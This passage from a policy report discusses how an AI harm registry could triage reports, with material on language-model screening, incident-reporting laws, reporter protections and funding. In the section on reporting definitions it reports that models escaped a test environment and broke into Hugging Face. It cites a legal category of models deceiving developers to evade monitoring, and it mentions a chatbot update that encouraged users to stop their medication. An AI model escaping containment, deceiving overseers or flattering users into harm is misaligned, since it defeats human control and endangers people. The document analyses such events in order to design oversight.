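| Caught by reading the highest EPSS scores | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

Random reading would have caught about two of the 40. EPSS caught eight times as many in 2025 but still missed most of them. The test was hard because it left out flaws that were already in CISA's catalogue after 30 days, which may have been the easiest to predict. The figures for early 2026 are too small to show which score is better.

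The results for CVSS also depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. Of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list for 2025, 1,678 went to flaws with the same score, 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the earliest published among them. Other choices could have caught as few as three or as many as nine of the 40, still well short of EPSS. In the 2026 group, the same rule filled every tied place with flaws published by 11 February, so it missed one from March that attackers went on to use. Any registry that sorts reports into a few broad grades will have this problem. If 2,000 complaints all count as "severe" and staff can read 500, the tie-breaker determines which 500 they read. When the Uppsala centre ranked 24,251 drug-event pairs in children's reports, it instead broke ties by putting those with the most recent reports first, according to *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*.

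A low EPSS score can also be misleading. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and that 22.4% had no earlier score at all. The study suggests that EPSS may therefore be unreliable, but exploitation is so rare that a flaw can score far below 0.5 and still be among the most dangerous. Martinuz and Ceravolo give the example of a flaw that scored 0.035 a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%. Three weeks later its score had risen to 0.638, and CISA listed it in March 2026. By then, a revised severity rating had dropped it from the CVSS list. Teams should therefore use EPSS to decide which reports to read first, not to exclude those below a fixed score.

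A registry of AI harm has nothing like EPSS, because nobody has the thousands of past cases needed to learn which complaints turn out to matter. But it could adapt NIST's rule by prioritizing products already under investigation or systems used in hospitals and courts.

But NIST and the Uppsala centre treat known problems in opposite ways. NIST puts known exploited flaws first, because its users need details to protect themselves. The Uppsala centre sets known side effects aside, because its task is to find new ones. An AI registry has to help users protect themselves from known problems and also find new ones. If it used a single queue with known problems first, complaints about last month's scandal could fill all 500 places. It should keep two queues, each with a fixed number of places, for example 200 for known problems and 300 for complaints that match nothing on file.

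### Measuring what the filter misses

The opening example assumes that the filter's recall is 80%. In practice, staff would have to measure it, which is hard. Reading the flagged reports shows how many of them are serious, but staff also have to read unflagged reports to learn how many serious ones the filter missed.

Suppose staff read a random 500 of the 9,425 unflagged reports, which takes a whole month's capacity. If 20 of the unflagged reports are serious, staff would expect to find one, and a third of the time they would find none. Finding one would be compatible with anywhere from one to about 105 missed serious reports, so the filter's recall could be anywhere between 43% and 99%. To find ten of the 20, staff would have to read half of the unflagged reports.

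Spreading the audit over several months makes it manageable. If staff use 50 of their 500 places each month for unflagged reports, they find about 63 serious reports a month instead of 70. After ten months they will have audited 500 unflagged reports. The estimate will still be as imprecise as before, and the filter or the products may have changed in the meantime.

Staff can audit more efficiently by checking where the filter is likely to fail. Suppose it handles Polish badly, so that all 20 missed reports are among 300 in Polish. A random 100 of those would contain six or seven serious ones, enough to reveal the fault. Staff can divide unflagged reports by language, length, product or type of reporter and read some from each group. When a court case or news story reveals a serious harm, they can also check whether the registry already held a report of it and whether the filter flagged that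 report.

Staff can also test the filter on reports they already know to be serious. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) warns that this can overestimate recall if the test cases were collected by searching, because a search is more likely to miss the cases that are hardest to recognise. The report comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, drug companies and academics to write guidance. If a registry's known serious reports all contain the word "hospital", for example, staff will learn little from them about how the filter treats a report that says "Dad never woke up".

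### Can a language model do the first reading?

Language models can sort reports by meaning and not only by keyword, and they already do some of this sorting about as well as people. In the medical device study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and the manufacturers classified the event differently in 6% of reports. But in 10,000 reports that would be 600 disagreements, more than the imaginary registry's staff could read.

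Judging whether a product caused the harm is more difficult. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) tested a system of four AI agents on 215 FAERS reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs. One agent searched the medical literature, one checked the drug's label, one decided whether a doctor could observe the event, and one weighed the case. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025. The results fed into the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions, such as whether the event began after the patient took the drug and whether something else could explain it. The total score classifies each pair as doubtful, possible, probable or definite.

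The system's class matched the experts' for 79.4% of pairs. The experts rated 56% of all pairs "doubtful", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched them 56% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.59.

For triage, the kind of error matters more than the overall rate. Suppose a registry used the system to discard doubtful pairs and keep the rest. It would keep 500 of the 695 pairs that the experts considered at least possible, a recall of 72%. The experts had rated all 195 of the pairs it lost "possible". It would also keep 102 of the 867 doubtful pairs, a false positive rate of 12%. Both figures are worse than those of the imaginary filter at the start of this section. Most of the disagreement came from the question about alternative causes, where the system was more likely than the experts to attribute the event to something else.

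Even these figures may overstate the system's performance. A junior assessor converted the agents' reasoning into Naranjo scores, and a junior assessor had also drafted the expert ratings, so the two sets were not fully independent. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the system should support experts rather than replace them. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can recover facts the reporter left out, and FAERS reports hardly ever include treatment dates.

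Lopez and colleagues cite earlier studies with lower agreement on the final class. In one, agreement rose from 45% to 72% when the researchers adjusted the model's settings. A registry should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or its settings.

Summaries can include false details or omit important ones. CIOMS cautions that language models can invent details in text that reads coherently and convincingly. Omissions can be just as bad. Lopez and colleagues gave their models at most 1,400 characters of each case, roughly 230 words. A person who complains about a chatbot may describe the harm only after several pages of conversation, and a limit that short would cut it out. Staff can use summaries to decide what to read next, but should open the original report before dismissing it.

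### How much should people check?

CIOMS distinguishes three roles for people. A human in the loop can step in on every decision. A human on the loop lets the system decide and monitors how well it works. A human in command decides whether to use the system at all. The right amount of checking depends on how much the system influences a decision and how much damage a mistake would do. CIOMS notes, for example, that a missed duplicate rarely hurts anyone, but late detection of a grave side effect of a widely used drug could be a public health disaster.

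For an AI registry, this suggests letting a program rank reports with only occasional checks, since a report ranked too low can still move up later. Closing a report for good would need more checking, because nobody will look at it again.

CIOMS also advises organisations to start with a lot of human checking and reduce it as the system is shown to work. If a program is found to miss serious cases, they may need to review every case it labelled non-serious until they understand the fault. Drug companies may have the staff for that. In the imaginary registry, reading the 9,425 reports would take 19 months. A registry that relies on a filter because it is short of staff needs a fallback that takes less staff time, such as running an older version of the filter on the same reports and reading only those on which the two versions disagree.

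### Reports written to please the filter

Once people know what gets a report read, some will word their reports accordingly. Suppose a forger adds 400 fake reports to the original 10,000, all worded so that the filter flags them. Staff now have 975 flagged reports, and reading 500 of them uncovers about 41 serious cases instead of 70. Staff therefore miss almost 30 more real victims, even though the forger never altered those victims' reports.

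vigiRank would be vulnerable to this in an open registry. It rewards complete, recent reports with a written account, which are easy to fake. In VigiBase, the reports at least pass through national agencies, so a forger can't easily pretend to be in four countries. A public web form offers no such protection.

Honest reporters can cause the same problem. If chatbots advise users to mention distress and medical costs, minor complaints will look like major ones, and the top grade will fill up, as has happened with CVSS scores of 9.8. People who write a short, plain complaint without help will be ranked lower.

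A registry can reduce the damage by basing part of the ranking on things the writer doesn't control, such as whether the provider has confirmed the conversation or whether unconnected people describe the same fault. The monthly audit also gives every unflagged report a small chance of reaching a human reader, however low its score.

### When AI writes and reads the reports

A language model that sorts complaints may share the faults of the model they are about. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous insulin dose because its training data contained a wrong conversion. If the registry uses the same model to sort complaints, the model may judge the advice correct and the complaint unfounded. The filter would then fail in the cases where the product is most at fault. No study has measured how often this happens in safety reports, but it is plausible enough to test for.

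Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two filters that each miss 20 of 100 serious reports would together miss four if their errors were unrelated, but all 20 if they missed the same reports. In the 2025 test, CVSS missed 35 of 40 vulnerabilities and EPSS missed 24. If those errors were unrelated, both scores would miss 40 × (35/40) × (24/40) = 21, which is the number Martinuz and Ceravolo found. The two scores use different information, CVSS the nature of the flaw and EPSS signs of what attackers are doing. Two language models trained on much the same text may be less independent, so a registry should pair its model with something simpler, such as a list of words that always send a report to a person.

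### When staff stop checking

People tend to trust a system that is usually right, which CIOMS calls automation bias. CIOMS also describes a "low prevalence effect", in which people overlook rare errors more often than common ones. A more accurate filter can therefore make the people checking it more likely to miss its errors. In the example, only about one in 470 unflagged reports is serious, so someone who has read 400 harmless complaints in a row may skim the next one.

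CIOMS suggests inserting simulated errors into training exercises to keep reviewers alert. A registry could do the same in its monthly audits by planting old serious reports among the unflagged ones, with a hidden label to keep them out of the statistics. It could also use the planted reports to measure how carefully staff read. If staff recognise only 12 of 20, they are probably overlooking about 40% of the real serious reports too. If an audit of 500 reports turned up one serious case, the estimate for all the unflagged reports would then be about 31 instead of 19.

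## Who should have to report, and who should run the registry?

Most reports of AI harm come from volunteers, but laws in the European Union and some US states now require certain AI companies to report serious incidents to a government. The EU and California define a reportable incident differently, and the definition largely determines how many reports arrive.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
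|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Authorities in the countries where it happened |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission |
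| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, which train the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, according to the governor's announcement of December 2025 | The state |

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident, and the first report may be incomplete. The company must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

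Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers few systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Most systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

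The AI Office gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

California's law covers "critical safety incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues list as follows:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
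- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

An analysis by the California State Assembly put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York uses California's definition of an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that deals with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

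### How the definition determines the number of reports

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover it, probably because the law counts losing control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, calls the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

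The table applies the two definitions to four events and compares them with a public form that accepts any complaint.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" | Open public form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's insulin advice puts a man in hospital | Probably | No | One or two reports |
| Discord wrongly bans more than 8,000 users | Only if it broke rules that protect fundamental rights | No | Possibly thousands |
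| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes, according to Herbosch | No | Few or none |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Yes, if it materially raises catastrophic risk | None, since outsiders cannot see it |

An event must be reported under EU law only if it meets the EU definition and involves a kind of system or model the law covers. As the last row shows, a duty on developers is worth having even if it produces one report a year, because no member of the public could send that report.

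California's definition will probably produce very few reports, because few companies train frontier models and the listed events are rare. Neither the European Commission nor California appears to have published a count, though SB 53 requires the state to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. That suggests the reports it already had did not include this information.

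The FDA, by contrast, has been processing about 16,000 reports a day. Many of these are compulsory too, since drug makers must pass on cases they hear about, but they must report a much wider range of events. So the number of reports depends more on how broadly a reportable event is defined than on whether reporting is compulsory.

Unclear definitions make the volume of reports hard to predict. The EU's definition includes "serious harm to property or the environment", and DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised such terms as vague. A cautious company may report every doubtful case, while a less cautious one may report none. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 but had published only a draft by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

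### A narrow duty and an open channel

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems. They recommend that governments at first require reports only of serious, narrowly defined events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Users and other companies could report anything else voluntarily. They argue mainly that broad criteria overwhelm an agency with trivial reports and hide the serious ones. They would place the duty on developers, who know most about how their systems fail.

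*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, also favoured mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. Gailmard and Spence contributed to it, so the two works are not independent of each other.

An obvious objection to a narrow definition is that it covers only the harms legislators have already imagined. California's definition missed a major incident within a year of the law's passage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect how other governments regulate AI. New York has already copied the definition, including this gap. The ChatGPT update of April 2025, which encouraged some users to stop taking their medication, would not have counted either unless it had led to a catastrophe.

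Gailmard and colleagues answer that the voluntary channel picks up unforeseen harms, and legislators then widen the definition. California, for example, amended its data breach law to cover new kinds of sensitive data such as biometric identifiers. But this works only if someone reads the voluntary reports and the definition is easy to change. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can ignore those from the public, and widening the definition takes a new law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August, after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Harms that attract less attention are unlikely to have such a powerful advocate.

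The objection therefore justifies making definitions easier to change, but not making every harm reportable. Gailmard and colleagues suggest regular reviews, expiry dates and letting the agency update the list itself. Legislators could also tie the duty to report to what a company does, such as by requiring a report whenever it withdraws or reverses an update for safety reasons. That would have covered the ChatGPT update even if nobody had foreseen flattery as a danger. A company might delay withdrawing a bad update to avoid the report, so the law should not penalise the withdrawal itself.

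Compulsory reports also depend on companies being honest about their own failures. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check what companies declare. An open channel is one such check. If 200 users complain about a harm the company should have reported and didn't, the regulator knows to ask the company about it.

### Reports about one system at a time

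Dai and colleagues propose a kind of open channel called aggregated individual reporting, which covers one named system. Anyone the system affects can describe a bad experience, the administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

Dai and colleagues stress combining reports because collecting complaints is not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank concerned, which must respond. This may resolve the individual case, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came out of patterns in the complaints, even though academics have found worrying trends in them. Staff who monitor VAERS look for patterns across reports and have found several vaccine side effects that way. FairFare, a scheme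 that collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped the drivers organise and led to legislation.

The company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outside body could run the registry. The company knows when it changed the model and can fix the fault, but it may define the scheme too narrowly or ignore the results. A hospital that uses an AI note-taking program can't rewrite the program, but it can warn its doctors and press the supplier. An outside body has the least information and has to rely on publicity or legal action.

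Vulnerability registries often let a software maker judge reports about its own product, which is tolerable because other engineers can repeat the steps that demonstrate the flaw. Most complaints of AI harm can't be checked this way, so an outside body should run the registry, and the law should require companies to give that body their update logs and usage totals.

### One registry or several?

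The FDA chose to merge its seven registries, which together cost about $37 million a year to operate, or roughly $6 a report. In March 2026 it launched AEMS, which replaced the four registries covering drugs, vaccines, cosmetics, animal drugs and animal food. Those for medical devices, human food and tobacco products were due to follow in May. At the launch, the agency forecast savings of about $120 million over five years, which would cut the annual cost to about $13 million, or a little over $2 a report.

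The saving is on computer systems, not on the staff time spent reading reports. If staff spent ten minutes on each of 6 million reports at $60 an hour, reading them would cost $60 million a year, well above the cost of all seven databases.

A merged registry can also detect problems that separate ones would miss. Suppose a health agency, a bank regulator and a transport agency each receive two reports that the same model invents figures when it summarises documents. If at least three reports are needed before testing for a link between a model and a problem, none of the agencies would run the test, but a shared database would hold six reports.

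On the other hand, a single registry is a single point of failure. When the NVD's contract for analysing flaws lapsed in February 2024, users of every kind of software lost that analysis at once. A central office is also unlikely to employ people who understand insulin doses, mortgage rules and aircraft. Gailmard and colleagues propose extending existing systems where possible, so that AI faults in medical devices go to the FDA and those in aviation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme run by NASA. They also suggest a central intake that forwards each report to the right agency. The two proposals are compatible if the central office keeps only an index of reports and the specialist agencies read the cases.

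Like linked registries, the law can create duplicates. Article 73 requires a report in each country where a serious incident occurred. One faulty update that seriously harms people in all 27 EU countries could produce a first report and a complete one for each country, or 54 in total. Each national authority must then notify the Commission. For some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the company instead reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to one national authority. California and New York might each also receive a report of the same incident.

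The easiest remedy is a shared identifier. The first registry to receive a report gives it a number, and every registry that forwards the report or adds to it keeps that number. A company that reports one fault to several governments should quote the same number each time. Each case also needs its own number, linked to the fault's number, so that the index doesn't count 50 victims of one fault as a single case.

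Without shared identifiers, registries must compare records to find duplicates. Two registries with 100,000 reports each have 10 billion pairs between them, in addition to the pairs within each. At one wrong match per million pairs, that adds 10,000 wrong matches. Some searching is unavoidable even with identifiers, because a patient's daughter who complains to a health agency won't know the report number that a clinic received from another registry. To compare records, registries need a common format for at least the product, version, date and type of harm. Privacy law may also prevent agencies from exchanging names, in which case they need a way to compare coded versions of the names.

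Registries also need to pass on corrections. If one registry finds that a report is forged, it should tell every registry that has a copy, or they will keep counting it. US law provides a partial model for sharing. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires federal agencies that receive a report of a cyberattack to pass it to CISA, and a council works to reconcile the agencies' reporting rules.

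### Protecting people who report

Companies worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. People who report a safety problem to aviation's ASRS get stronger protection. They are shielded from civil liability and from some penalties, such as suspension of a pilot's certificate, and the public sees only anonymised reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

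They would offer a similar safe harbour to AI companies that report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. Such a rule should limit only what regulators can do with the report. If it also stopped victims from suing, a company could escape paying for the harm by being the first to report it.

Employees who report need protection from dismissal. SB 53 bans retaliation against "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The law may not protect an engineer who discloses that a chatbot encourages individual users to harm themselves, because the danger falls below the catastrophic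 threshold.

Members of the public mainly need privacy, since their reports may describe illness, debt or abuse. They may also need protection from defamation claims, because a large company can silence a complainant with a lawyer's letter. A law could protect honest complaints to the registry but not knowingly false ones. The AI Incident Database offers no formal legal protection, though this matters less while most of its entries are based on published news.

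### Who may read the reports?

All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public at least some access to their data. Outside readers can find problems that agencies miss. In a project called RADAR, which began in 1998, academics investigated individual cases and identified reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine monitoring had not detected. Their findings led to warnings and changes to drug labels.

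The FDA's AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, without information that identifies patients. By contrast, California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on the annual summary.

Publishing reports in real time would be risky for an AI harm registry that lets anyone submit them. A forger could submit eleven false self-harm complaints about a rival in the morning and send journalists the link that afternoon, before staff had checked for duplicates or shared wording. Removing names may not keep people anonymous. A report about a man of 71 who overdosed on insulin on 3 June could identify him to anyone in his village.

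After a short delay for checks, a registry could at first publish only the coded fields, with a label showing whether anyone has verified the report. Researchers who agree to confidentiality rules could read the full text, which would still allow independent work like RADAR's. The registry should not let the companies concerned decide who gets access. Vulnerability registries need a delay because details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, so finders and suppliers often agree to publish a flaw only after it is fixed.

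### Who would pay?

Public money is the usual source of funding, but it may fall short or stop. The US AI Safety Institute, the government's technical centre for AI, had a budget of $10 million in 2024 for all its work, about a quarter of what the FDA's seven databases cost to run. Under the EU's new regulation, the AI Office should have adequate resources, but the amount is left to the annual budget.

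The AI Office can also bill companies that break the rules for the cost of supervising them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These charges can pay for investigations but not for routine reading of reports, since companies that comply owe nothing, and fines go into the EU's general budget.

A levy on AI companies would be steadier. It should be based on each company's number of users, because a charge per report would let companies save money by making their complaint forms hard to find. If the products a registry covered had 500 million users between them, $37 million a year would come to about 7 cents per user. Companies would also have to declare their user numbers, which would give the registry part of the denominator it lacks. They would have a reason to understate those numbers, so someone would need to audit them. The money should go through a public body, so that no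 company can threaten to withdraw its share when the registry publishes a warning about its product.
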